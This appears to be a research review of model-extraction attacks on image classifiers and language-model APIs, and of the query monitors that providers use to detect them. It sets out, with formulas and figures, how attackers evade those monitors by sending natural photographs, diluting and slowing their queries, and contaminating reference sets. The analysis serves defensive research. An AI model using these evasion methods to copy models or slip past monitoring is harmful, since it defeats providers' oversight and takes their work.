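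The search also had the wrong target. It pulled every image towards one central point, but VarDetect compares the account's queries with training images spread around that point. Suppose the training images vary around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in ten of the encoder's 32 dimensions. By VarDetect's formula, a set of queries exactly at the centre would then score about 1, four times the threshold, so even a perfectly successful search could have set off the alarm.

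The experiment may have failed for a simpler reason. The formula in the paper adds the step, which would move each image away from the benign centre instead of towards it. This could be a misprint, because an appendix correctly subtracts the step in a similar formula for moving towards a target. But if the experiment used the printed formula, its failure is not evidence of VarDetect's robustness.

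Other researchers have steered encoders of this general type. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) altered images so that a variational autoencoder would represent them much like a target image the attacker chose. They demonstrated their methods on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces, with the same kind of full access to the model. VarDetect's encoder may be harder to steer because Pal and colleagues trained it to separate clean images from noisy ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also describes earlier attacks on such encodings as possible but much harder than attacks on classifiers. The failure of one method on digits is therefore not surprising, and it doesn't show how a better method would do.

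Yao and colleagues' test of FDINet, a monitor that judges each query by its distance from selected training images, shows how much the choice of query matters. Their attacker had a small batch of the victim's training data and used a public image network as a substitute for the victim's. It used a more sophisticated optimiser than Pal and colleagues did to make each query's internal features resemble those of the training images.

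Shaping synthetic queries this way barely changed the detection rate. For natural photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier by the Knockoff Net attack, the rate was about 80% for unaltered photographs in batches of 50, and it fell to 51.3% with one public network and 32.1% with another. On skin lesions it fell from 88.7% to between 56% and 64%, while on faces and traffic signs it barely changed. Yao and colleagues call the overall decrease slight, which seems inconsistent with the CIFAR-10 results. The natural photographs probably needed less change to look normal, since Yao and colleagues note that they may overlap with the training set.

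Attackers have fooled similar detectors before, which is also a reason for caution. Pal and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner showing that it is easy to fool a network trained to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier go wrong. Later detectors of such inputs kept a record of past queries, as extraction monitors do, and looked for suspicious similarities among them. According to a University of Michigan listing for an invention by its researchers, adapting attacks to these detectors raised the success rate against prominent ones from near 0% to nearly 100%. Those attackers needed only to fool the victim model, whereas an extraction attacker also needs thousands of answers that are still useful for training. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues measured how well a copy learns from the altered queries. Liu and colleagues did measure this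 for text queries selected to lower the monitor's score, and found that the copy got worse.

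## What changes when the attacker uses real data close to the victim's domain?

An attacker can send real images from public collections instead of altered ones. These queries lack the regular distances that made altered images detectable, and the closer they are to the victim's domain, the less the attacker has to disguise them.

### How the attacker chooses the images

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) describes the best-known attack of this type. In its simplest form, the attacker draws queries at random from a large public collection, such as the 1.2 million photographs in ILSVRC, a 1,000-class part of the ImageNet database. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the victim was trained on or what its classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial image-analysis service and made a reasonable copy for as little as $30.

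Random sampling wastes queries on irrelevant images, such as photos of dogs sent to a bird species classifier. In an adaptive version of the attack, the attacker arranges the collection's labels in a tree and adjusts the chance of drawing from each branch after every answer. A branch's chance rises if the victim classifies its images with high confidence, if the answers include classes that have been rare so far, or if the copy's prediction differs from the victim's.

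The reward for confidence matters most to a monitor. A victim tends to be confident about images like those it trained on, so an attacker who follows this reward moves towards the victim's domain without knowing what that domain is. However, each query then depends on earlier answers, which may leave a pattern in the order of the queries. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) excludes adaptive querying from its threat model because such querying has "unusual temporal structures".

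*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the copy's predictions to select queries. The attacker sends the victim a random batch of photographs from a collection, trains a copy on the answers and runs the copy on the rest. The next batch can consist of images for which the copy's predictions are least certain, images whose predictions differ most from those for images already sent, or images that the copy would classify differently after a small alteration. The attacker tests any altered images only on the copy and sends the victim the original photographs.

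In the ActiveThief tests, choosing queries at random worked almost as well as the best selection method. With 30,000 queries and only the winning label returned, random choice reached 76.82% agreement on CIFAR-10, against 78.36% for the best method. On traffic signs, the figures were 83.84% and 86.71%. An attacker worried that careful selection might look suspicious could therefore choose at random and lose two or three percentage points of agreement.

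### Why natural photographs have ordinary distances

The distances that PRADA tests vary smoothly when the queries are photographs from a public collection, because no fixed step separates one photograph from another. Mei and colleagues attribute PRADA's failure to detect such queries to its assumption that an attacker's queries come from different distributions. That assumption holds when an attacker mixes a few genuine images with many altered ones, but not when every photograph comes from the same collection.

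In the ActiveThief tests, PRADA detected the Papernot attack, which alters genuine images, after 210 queries on handwritten digits, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs. It raised no alarm during ActiveThief's 30,000 queries on any of the three classifiers. The distribution of distances between queries stayed roughly bell-shaped, even though the attacker was choosing photographs for how much they would improve the copy.

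### Three monitors against the same attacks

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared PRADA, VarDetect and their own monitor, HODA, on two victims, each trained on a different CIFAR image collection. The attacker queried each victim with images from either the other CIFAR collection or Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The researchers simulated 10,000 attacking accounts for each attack and 10,000 honest ones. The range reported for HODA covers its versions with five and eleven saved copies of the victim.

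| Victim and its accuracy | Attacker's images | Copy's accuracy with probabilities / label only | PRADA, 500 queries | VarDetect, 100 queries | VarDetect, 500 queries | HODA, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94.36% | CIFAR-100 | 79.86% / 66.88% | 4.4% | 0.66% | 73.82% | 93.82% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 94.36% | Tiny ImageNet | 78.86% / 71.29% | 1.6% | 16.58% | 100% | 93.86% to 100% |
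| CIFAR-100, 76.38% | CIFAR-10 | 51.09% / 23.20% | 0% | 1.76% | 93.08% | 97.08% to 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 76.38% | Tiny ImageNet | 60.36% / 32.88% | 0% | 7.38% | 99.91% | 97.79% to 100% |

None of the monitors flagged more than 0.15% of honest accounts. The copies reached their accuracies after training on all 50,000 answers. An attacker stopped after 100 queries would have only 0.2% of that data.

Two attacks that used altered images produced copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier that were 41.00% and 43.33% accurate, and PRADA detected at least 94% of the accounts running them within 500 queries. Switching to photographs nearly doubled the copy's accuracy, and PRADA almost never detected the attacker.

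On the CIFAR-100 classifier, PRADA did worse than random guessing at telling attackers from honest customers. After 1,000 queries, an attacker sending CIFAR-10 photographs looked more normal than an honest customer in about 87% of pairings. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to let most honest accounts through would let through an even larger share of attackers.

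VarDetect's detection rates at 100 queries are low partly because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set its threshold by HODA's strict rule. When attackers sent Tiny ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier, VarDetect ranked an attacker above an honest customer 94% of the time, but only 16.58% of attackers crossed the threshold. A provider that accepted more false alarms would have caught more attackers.

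VarDetect also did worse on CIFAR-100 photographs than on Tiny ImageNet ones. A likely reason is that both CIFAR collections come from the same larger set of tiny pictures, so an encoder trained to tell clean images from noisy ones represents them similarly. HODA instead uses the victim's training history, which reflects both the classes the victim learned to separate and how the pictures look.

HODA's advantage may be smaller in practice than in this comparison. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues took the simulated honest customers' images from the same test set as the images they used to define normal behaviour, although they drew the two groups separately. Real customers' images would differ more from those reference images, which would force a more lenient threshold.

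### How close is close?

Mazeika and colleagues call the choice of query data an important variable, and note that earlier studies used data ranging from highly similar to the victim's to unrelated. Orekondy and colleagues measured closeness by the share of the victim's classes that also appear in the public collection. One such collection, ILSVRC, contained 42% of the classes in Caltech256 (256 kinds of everyday object), 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and 0% of the grades of diabetic eye disease.

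Detection depends instead on the share of the attacker's images that belong to the victim's domain. Even a 42% overlap does little to hide the attack if the attacker samples at random. The overlap covers about 108 of the victim's 256 object classes, which make up only about 11% of ILSVRC's 1,000 classes. If the classes are of similar size, roughly nine in ten of the attacker's photographs show something the victim model was not trained to recognise.

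This may explain why HODA still worked on Caltech256. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used ILSVRC photographs to attack a Caltech256 object classifier and a classifier of 200 bird species. The copies reached 72.2% accuracy on objects, compared with the victim's 77.2%, and 59.3% on birds, compared with 73.7%. With 100 queries, HODA caught at least 99.87% of the attacking accounts on both. Both victims had started from a network trained on similar photographs in ImageNet, but the attack photographs still appeared hard for the finished classifiers to classify.

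Data closer to the victim's domain make an attack harder to detect. In tests of HODA, the attacker mixed public photographs with genuine images from the victim's domain. As the number of queries grew, HODA detected every mixture at a high rate except the one sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier that contained 90% genuine images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues expected more queries to improve that result too, but they had too few test images to go beyond 4,000.

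### The case for testing the whole account

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, argue that a monitor can separate natural attack queries from honest ones if it judges several together. This is the conference version of D-ADD, the monitor that returns random labels to suspicious accounts. For each class c, the provider stores the mean μʳ and covariance Σʳ of the training images' internal features. The monitor computes the same quantities, μᵃ and Σᵃ, for the account's recent queries in that class, and measures the gap by the squared Fréchet distance:

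$$d_c=\lVert\mu^r_c-\mu^a_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma^r_c+\Sigma^a_c-2\left(\Sigma^r_c\Sigma^a_c\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

The first term measures how far the account's average is from the class centre, and the second compares how the features spread around their averages. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

In very small windows, the score is close to an average of how far single queries lie from their class centres, and hardly compares distributions at all. Eight queries to a ten-class classifier leave only one or two in each class that appears. If a class contains only one query x, its covariance is zero and the distance becomes ‖μʳ − x‖² + tr Σʳ. Averaging helps because honest customers send some odd images and attackers send some ordinary ones.

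Mei and colleagues compared the monitors at thresholds that accept 95% of honest queries. When an attacker sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, two methods that judge each query separately let through 34% and 35% of the attack queries, and PRADA let through 96%. The new monitor let none through with a window of eight.

Detection was weaker with the two collections reversed. When the attacker sent CIFAR-10 photographs to a CIFAR-100 classifier, the monitor needed a window of 256 and still accepted 11% of the attack queries. Mei and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the high quality of the attack queries relative to honest ones. They did not test HODA, which caught at least 97% of attackers after 100 queries in the same pairing, with far fewer false alarms, but on a different victim.

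Their tests of actual copying were more favourable to the defence. Without it, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.11% accuracy and the copy of the CIFAR-100 classifier reached 49.31%. With it, these fell to 10.29% and 5.22%; random guessing would give 10% and 1%. The defence lowered each victim's accuracy on its own test images by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Attacks are harder to detect when honest customers send slightly unusual data. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Mei and colleagues simulated honest customers with digits from another source. The monitor then let through 8% of the attack queries, and 14% when those customers sent only three of the ten digits. In the extended version of the work, the monitor first moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes to which the victim model assigns high probability. That reduced the two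 figures to 2% and 6%.

The same adjustment seems to have made detection worse on photographs. When honest customers sent the CIFAR-10 classifier pictures from another collection, the share of attack queries let through rose from 1–2% to 3–6% with the adjustment, using the same window of 16. The adjustment also moves an attacker's photograph towards a class centre if the victim model classifies it confidently.

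### Whether the gap exists at all

Mei and colleagues make a "fundamental assumption" that honest queries are, overall, closer in meaning to the training data than attack queries are, and that the victim's internal features capture the difference. They defend it by arguing that someone with enough data from the victim's domain could train a comparable model without copying the victim.

That defence leaves out the cost of labels. A hospital's competitor might have thousands of unlabelled scans but no specialists to grade them, and the victim's answers would supply the labels. The competitor's queries could come from the same distribution as an honest hospital's, in which case a test that compares distributions could not tell them apart.

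Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, reject the assumption for a broader reason. Large models now train on vast and varied public data, and attackers may hold similarly broad data that suits the task. Telling hostile queries from honest ones then becomes unreliable or infeasible. They propose to treat all customers alike, and to replace the victim with a model that is harder to copy:

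$$\min_{d}\max_{f_s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L(f_t(x),d(x))-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,L(f_s(x),d(x))$$

Here f_t is the original model, d is the model customers will query, f_s is a simulated attacker's copy, and L measures how much two models' answers differ. The first term keeps d faithful to the original on ordinary data P. The second term rewards d when even the best copy imitates it badly on P̃, a set of cropped, recoloured and distorted training images that stand in for the attacker's queries. The constant λ sets their relative weight. Cheng and colleagues train three such models with different architectures and average their answers.

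The model's accuracy for honest customers on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 94.91% to 95.46% with the defence. The defence cut the copy's accuracy from 87.36% to 40.70% against an attack that generates its own queries and sees all the model's probabilities, but only from 84.67% to 71.04% against one that needs just the labels.

These results provide little evidence for or against the premise that detection fails. The main experiments use attacks with generated queries, which start far from the victim's domain and should be the easiest for a monitor to recognise. Cheng and colleagues report that their defence beat others by more than 5% in many cases against the Knockoff Nets attack, but they did not test whether an account-level monitor could have detected that attack.

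The disagreement is mostly about which victims matter. A classifier of bird species has a narrow domain, and most public photographs fall outside it. The HODA and D-ADD results show that a monitor needs few queries to detect attacks on such a model. Honest customers ask a general-purpose model about almost everything, so their queries may look just like public text or images. Cheng and colleagues' premise is more plausible for that kind of model, though their own tests used small classifiers.

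### Realistic queries from a diffusion model

An attacker with no suitable photographs can now generate some. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to attack classifiers without any data from the victim's domain. Earlier attacks of this kind trained a generator from scratch, so their first few thousand queries were little more than noise, which did almost nothing to train the copy and made the account easy to notice.

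Stable Diffusion turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The DiMEx attacker searches for latent vectors whose pictures leave the victim uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its class probabilities. Around each one, the attacker generates a cloud of slightly different pictures and sends them all, so that the copy learns how the victim's answers change nearby. These were the agreement rates after 2,000 queries to victims that returned only a label:

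| Victim | DiMEx | Knockoff Nets | Generator trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 52.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| Traffic signs | 55.4% | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 45.2% | 41.5% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

These are still poor copies, and the lead over a generator trained from scratch had disappeared on most of the victims by 100,000 queries. It is also unclear how much the search contributed, because a victim that returns only a label gives an answer with zero entropy every time, so the search as described would have no signal to guide it. The advantage may have come simply from sending realistic pictures.

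Thesia and Suthar then tested defences on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was 84.9%. PRADA reduced it to 61.2%, and a filter that compares each query with its nearest neighbours reduced it to 68.2%. They say PRADA's result was weak because the queries resemble natural images.

Their own defence combines two checks. The first compares the victim's answer with those of several smaller models trained on parts of the same data, and flags queries on which too few of them agree. Alone, it reduced the success rate to 55.4%. The second check uses the order of the queries. It records the victim's internal features h_t for each query, computes the change from the previous query, v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and measures whether successive changes point in the same direction. This reduced the success rate to 41.2% alone and to 21.6% with the first check. Together, the two checks lowered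 accuracy for honest users by 1.4%.

The idea behind the sequence check is that a searching attacker moves steadily in one direction, while an honest customer's steps have no consistent direction and score about 0. The second half of this is wrong for customers who send unrelated images. If the queries are independent and their features have covariance Σ, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert v_t\rVert^2}=\frac{-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}=-\frac12$$

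The score is negative because an unusual query is normally followed by a more typical one, so the second step tends to undo the first. This makes monitoring easier because it widens the gap between honest customers and an attacker whose queries move steadily.

But the same calculation applies inside each of DiMEx's clouds. The attacker draws those pictures independently around one point, so the steps between them should also score about −1/2, just like an honest customer's. Only the moves between clouds could show a steady direction. The reported drop to 41.2% therefore needs another explanation, and Thesia and Suthar give no scores for honest or attacking accounts that would explain it. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the check and reordered the queries.

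They also did not test VarDetect, HODA or D-ADD, so their results do not show that realistic pictures defeat monitors that compare an account's queries with the victim's own data. HODA might work well here, because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that most hard images lie at the borders between classes, and the DiMEx search, when the victim returns probabilities, looks for pictures that the victim classifies with little confidence. Such pictures can look natural and still be very unusual queries for that classifier.

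## Does slowing down or spreading out the queries help?

An attacker can slow down by leaving more time between extraction queries or by sending more ordinary queries between them. The difference matters because the published monitors mostly count queries and don't measure the time between them.

### Waiting and diluting

Slowing down the queries does not by itself help an attacker evade VarDetect, whose window is a fixed number of queries, or PRADA, which keeps its record indefinitely. Pal and colleagues tested a "spaced-out" attacker that put ordinary images between the attack queries, so their test measured the effect of dilution rather than delay.

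Waiting helps if the provider deletes old records after a fixed time, or judges only the queries from one hour or one week. A slow account may then never send enough queries to be worth testing. Khilar monitored only accounts with at least 10 queries in a week, and notes that a patient attacker would hide below that level. A single account gains little from this, because 50,000 queries at nine a week would take about 107 years. Waiting also keeps an attacker under an hourly query limit, but it does not by itself evade a test of what the queries contain.

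Waiting helps most when other people's traffic fills the window. If honest colleagues send 10,000 queries a day through a shared account, an attacker can add 526 a day and keep the attack share at 5%. Collecting 50,000 answers would take 95 days, but the attacker would pay for no cover queries.

Liu and colleagues say their tests at low attack shares cover slow extraction. They built the windows of queries for these tests offline by mixing attack and honest queries in fixed proportions. The monitor saw only the text, so the results show the effect of diluting attack queries with honest ones. Liu and colleagues say a real deployment could add timestamps, rate limits and evidence accumulated across windows.

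### How the attack share trades against the window

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of a diluted window is ρ times that of an undiluted attack. Liu and colleagues use the squared MMD, so if D is the full distance MMD(P_a, P_b), an attack share of ρ adds ρ²D² to the window's score. An honest window doesn't score exactly zero, because a finite sample never matches the reference set perfectly. For a window of n queries, this random error is about c/n, where c depends on the similarity function, the variety of honest queries and the false positive rate that the provider accepts. The attack stands out when

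$$\rho^2D^2>\frac{c}{n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \rho\sqrt n>\kappa=\frac{\sqrt c}{D}$$

Making the window four times as long halves the share of attack queries that can go undetected in it. The same relationship holds for the histogram monitor HODA, although it uses a different distance measure.

Statistical theory supports this scaling. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (Cheng, Cloninger and Coifman, 2017) proves that its version of the MMD test becomes reliable if √n times the difference between the two distributions keeps growing. *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020) analyses a related test in a borderline case where a fraction 1/√N of one sample comes from a different distribution, with N the total number of observations. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the smallest MMD that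 any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the ordinary MMD test achieves that rate. It also notes that an MMD test with a fixed similarity function is not optimal for some other kinds of difference, so a different statistic might do better against a particular attack.

Suppose the attacker needs K useful queries. Against a fixed window of n, the attack share can stay at κ/√n, which means a constant query multiplier of √n/κ. If the monitor keeps the whole record, the window grows with the attack. The share K/N must then satisfy (K/N)√N ≤ κ, where N is the total number of queries. The two totals are

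$$N_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{K\sqrt n}{\kappa},\qquad N_{\text{unlimited}}=\left(\frac{K}{\kappa}\right)^2$$

If κ = 1 and the detector has a 1,500-query window, an attacker who needs 50,000 useful queries can put about 39 of them in each window, a share of 2.6%, and needs about 1.9 million queries in total. If the detector has unlimited memory, the total is 2.5 billion, of which only one in 50,000 is useful. At one query per second, the first attack would take 22 days and the second 79 years. Doubling the number of useful queries would double the total against the fixed window and quadruple it against unlimited memory.

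If the detector keeps a record of every query, an attacker has to keep reducing the share of attack queries as the record grows to stay hidden. At any constant share ρ, the attacker crosses the detection threshold after about κ²/ρ² queries, having collected only κ²/ρ useful answers.

### What the window-length tests found

Liu and colleagues tested different window lengths on five of their fourteen pairs of attack and honest query sets. The third column below is calculated from the first two.

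| Window | Attack share | ρ√n | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 5% | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 100 queries | 10% | 1.0 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 5% | 1.9 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 queries | 10% | 3.9 | 93.6% |

Detection rises with ρ√n, and a 5% share in a long window is far easier to detect than a 10% share in a short one. These results support the formula but don't test it closely, because no two rows have the same ρ√n. A sharper test would compare a 5% share of 1,500 queries with a 10% share of 375, which should be equally easy to detect if the formula holds.

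The constant κ varies widely between attacks. When attack queries made up 5% of 1,500 queries, the detection rate across the fourteen pairs ranged from 4% to 100%, and it was lowest where the attack text most resembled the honest text. The worked example uses κ = 1 only for convenience.

Staying near the threshold in each window also doesn't keep the whole account free of alarms. At ρ√n = 1, the monitor flagged 4.8% of the 100-query windows. With that window length, an attacker who wanted 50,000 useful queries would send 500,000 in total, which would fill 5,000 windows and set off about 240 alarms. An honest account of the same size would set off up to 60, based on the highest false positive rate in these tests, 1.2%. A provider could therefore tell the two accounts apart by counting alarms, though not from any single window.

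A provider could go further and average the scores of all an account's windows. If the windows are independent, averaging N/n of them divides the random error by √(N/n), and the attacker's total becomes

$$N=\left(\frac{K}{\kappa}\right)^{4/3}n^{1/3}$$

| How the monitor uses the record | Attack share that can hide | Query multiplier | Total for 50,000 useful queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 100-query window separately | 10% | 10 | 500,000 |
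| Each 1,500-query window separately | 2.6% | 39 | 1.9 million |
| Average score of all 1,500-query windows | 0.24% | 422 | 21 million |
| The whole record as one window | 0.002% | 50,000 | 2.5 billion |

All four rows use κ = 1. The provider can move from the second row to the third by keeping only a running average of the scores, without storing old queries.

### Accumulating evidence without a window

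Repeated testing also gives honest accounts more chances to set off a false alarm. Khilar's monitor, which looks for groups of accounts that act together, tested each week's traffic at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. On the later of two periods of chat logs, about a quarter of runs without an attack raised an alarm within 16 weeks.

Khilar also tried a stricter rule that accumulates evidence across weeks and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. One version of the monitor caught an undisguised campaign in the first week under weekly alarms and in the third week under the stricter rule. On the earlier logs, a campaign in which half the prompts were natural lasted three weeks under weekly alarms and 15 under the stricter rule. On the later logs, this version typically missed the mixed campaign for the full 16 weeks under either rule.

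*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses CuSum, a standard method of accumulating evidence. For each observation, the detector divides its likelihood under attack by its likelihood under normal conditions, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The detector resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold so that false alarms occur on average once every γ observations.

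The average delay before detecting an unchanging attack grows only with the logarithm of γ. Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who knows γ and moves closer to normal behaviour as γ grows. They call the adversary covert if the delay is of the same order as γ, meaning a real alarm takes about as long as a false one.

The usual approximations for CuSum imply that an attacker must keep the attack share to about 1/√γ to stay covert, with γ replacing the window length n. A provider that accepted one false alarm per million queries from an account would limit the share to about 0.1%, again with the constant set to 1. This form of CuSum requires the distribution of the attack queries, which a provider usually doesn't know.

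### The square-root law

The same scaling applies to secret messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) show in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that in n uses of a noisy radio channel, a sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n without an observer being able to tell that a transmission is taking place, provided the sender knows a lower limit on the observer's noise. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the observer becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode the message reliably.

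The reason lies in relative entropy, a measure of how much evidence each observation gives, on average, for telling one distribution from another. If a small disturbance δ changes the distribution from P₀ to P₁, then

$$\mathcal D(P_0\Vert P_1)\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}J$$

where J, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the distribution is to the disturbance. The evidence from n independent observations adds up to nδ²J/2. To keep it below a fixed level, δ has to shrink as 1/√n, so the total disturbance nδ can grow only as √n. In an extraction attack, the disturbance is the attack share ρ and the total is the number of useful queries. Bash and colleagues point out that steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files, has a similar law: a sender can safely alter about √n of a file's n symbols.

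Their result is more general than the MMD calculation because the sender's protection holds against even the best possible statistical test. The observer can enforce the limit with a simple measurement of signal power. This suggests that a basic statistic computed over a long record can help a provider more than a sophisticated one over a short record.

The law applies only if honest customers at least occasionally send every kind of query that the attacker uses. A single extraction query that no honest customer would send can identify the attacker.

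Khilar applies the law to extraction, allowing for the fact that honest users also send some useful queries. If a fraction p of honest queries are useful to the attacker, then in n queries the attacker can collect pn without changing the distribution at all, and can add about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

more, where α is the false positive rate. In the chat logs, 1.48% of honest queries fell in the mathematical region that the attacker wanted. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, the attacker could collect about 291 useful queries at the ordinary rate and add only 51 more.

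The 291 matter more in the long run because their number grows in proportion to n. At a rate of 1.48%, an attacker could make 50,000 useful queries by sending about 3.4 million in total. The earlier example, which counted every cover query as useless, required 2.5 billion. But the attacker would need tens of thousands of useful prompts that looked exactly like those of real users.

### Why unlimited memory is worth less in practice

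The 2.5 billion figure also assumes that honest queries are independent and that every honest account draws them from the same distribution. Honest customers often send runs of related queries, so their scores vary more than the formula predicts. They also have lasting habits, which don't average out over a longer record. If honest accounts typically lie at a distance h from the reference set, the provider has to tolerate that distance however many queries it stores. An attack share below about h/D then goes undetected, and the attacker's multiplier is constant again.

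Khilar's data suggest that this is a serious problem for a monitor that flags traffic by distance alone. Detection of a diluted campaign fell to one half when its squared MMD from the reference traffic was about 0.035. The most distinctive groups of honest accounts had a median squared MMD of 0.145, about four times as large, so a distance threshold low enough to catch the campaign would also flag those groups. Khilar's monitor could avoid flagging them because it did not classify them by distance.

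The size of the reference set is another limit, because a sample of m reference queries has its own random error, which doesn't shrink as the account's record grows. Khilar used up to 100,000 honest queries as a reference. With a set of that size, unlimited memory works about as well as a window of 100,000 queries, so the multiplier levels off near 316 and the total near 16 million.

Ordinary traffic also changes over time. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks of traffic, those thresholds raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. A provider can correct for this by updating the reference set and the thresholds from recent traffic, but a slow attacker can then influence both.

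### When attack queries enter the reference set

The queries from an attack that raises no alarm may end up in the data that the provider later treats as ordinary. Queries that do raise an alarm can also end up there if a security team mistakenly judges the alarm to be false, since Pal and colleagues suggest that the provider might then add that user's queries to VarDetect's training data.

Liu and colleagues measured the damage by adding attack queries to the reference set and recalculating the threshold. They used 1,500-query windows and averaged the results over their fourteen pairs of query sets.

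| Attack queries in the reference set | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries detected | Windows with 10% attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The monitor still detected every window made up entirely of attack queries. The other results look erratic, but the mixture model explains them well. If a fraction q of the reference set consists of attack queries, a window with attack share ρ lies at a distance

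$$\mathrm{MMD}=|\rho-q|\,D$$

A window whose attack share ρ matches the reference set's contamination q looks ordinary, which is why detection fell to 0.3% and 0.0% in the two cases where they matched. An honest window has ρ = 0, so it lies as far from a reference set with 5% contamination as a 5% attack does from a clean one. The monitor flagged 62.7% of honest windows when the reference set was 5% contaminated, and 59.7% of 5% attacks when it was clean. All four combinations in which ρ and q differ by five percentage points gave rates between 57% and 63%, which is the best evidence in the study that the distance is proportional to the attack share.

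Contamination of 1% of the reference set may be the most dangerous case for a provider, because it nearly halved the detection of windows with a 5% attack share without raising the false positive rate. Contamination of 5% or 10% would be hard to overlook, because the monitor would flag most honest windows. One account would also have difficulty contaminating a large shared reference set that heavily, because making up 5% of a million queries takes 50,000 attack queries. The risk is greater if the provider keeps a small reference set or judges each account against its own past queries.

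Khilar found that contaminated calibration data can also cause the monitor to miss attacks. A campaign spread over 50 accounts grew steadily through the eight weeks the provider used for calibration. Detection then fell from 95% to 12% on the earlier logs. On the later logs, detection by the most robust version of the monitor fell from 98% to 32%.

The two studies differ in how they set the threshold. Liu and colleagues compare batches drawn from the same contaminated set, so the threshold hardly changes and honest traffic begins to look unusual. Khilar sets the threshold from the scores of whole past weeks, so weeks that contain part of the campaign raise it. A longer history doesn't necessarily help. A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of past scores, so contaminated periods can determine the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history.

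Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted reference set, controlling what enters it, repeatedly checking the monitor against recent honest traffic, and using estimates that a few bad queries can't distort. They did not test these recommendations. Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of the reference set and calibration data alongside the updated ones. In one test, a frozen reference set raised detection of the growing campaign from 12% to 44%, with a false positive rate of 5.2%. Khilar also tried to detect such campaigns by looking for a growing gap between scores against the frozen and updated reference sets, but this caught only 3% of them.

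## Does imitation work against monitors of language-model traffic?

A monitor of language-model traffic usually passes each query through a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns text into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Liu and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, which leaves only its direction. If two embeddings are at an angle θ, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos θ, and the Gaussian similarity score in the MMD formula becomes

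$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-\cos\theta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The monitor therefore compares texts only by how closely their directions agree, which roughly measures how similar they are in topic and style. It averages this score over four values of σ so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any one value.

Attackers imitate ordinary text traffic mostly by choosing which queries to send, because they can't shift a sentence by a small fixed step as they can the pixels of an image. They have to reword the sentence or send a different one. They have many queries to choose from, since a textbook question is both a useful training example and an ordinary thing to ask a chatbot.

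Honest users also send language models far more varied queries than they send a narrow image classifier. The reference set must therefore be broad, so more kinds of extraction query fit within it, and the provider needs a more lenient threshold.

### Fourteen tests of one monitor

Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on queries from four published extraction methods, each paired with one or more sets of honest queries.

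| Extraction method | Attacker's queries | Honest queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Medical questions that the attacker generates | Medical queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | 1 |
| Model Leeching | Questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, inside a fixed template | The same dataset's questions without the template | 1 |
| MeaeQ | Text drawn from Wikipedia | Hate-speech data, news, and two sets of film reviews | 4 |
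| BERT-API | Random words or sentences drawn from Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs (MNLI), SQuAD, and yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 8 |

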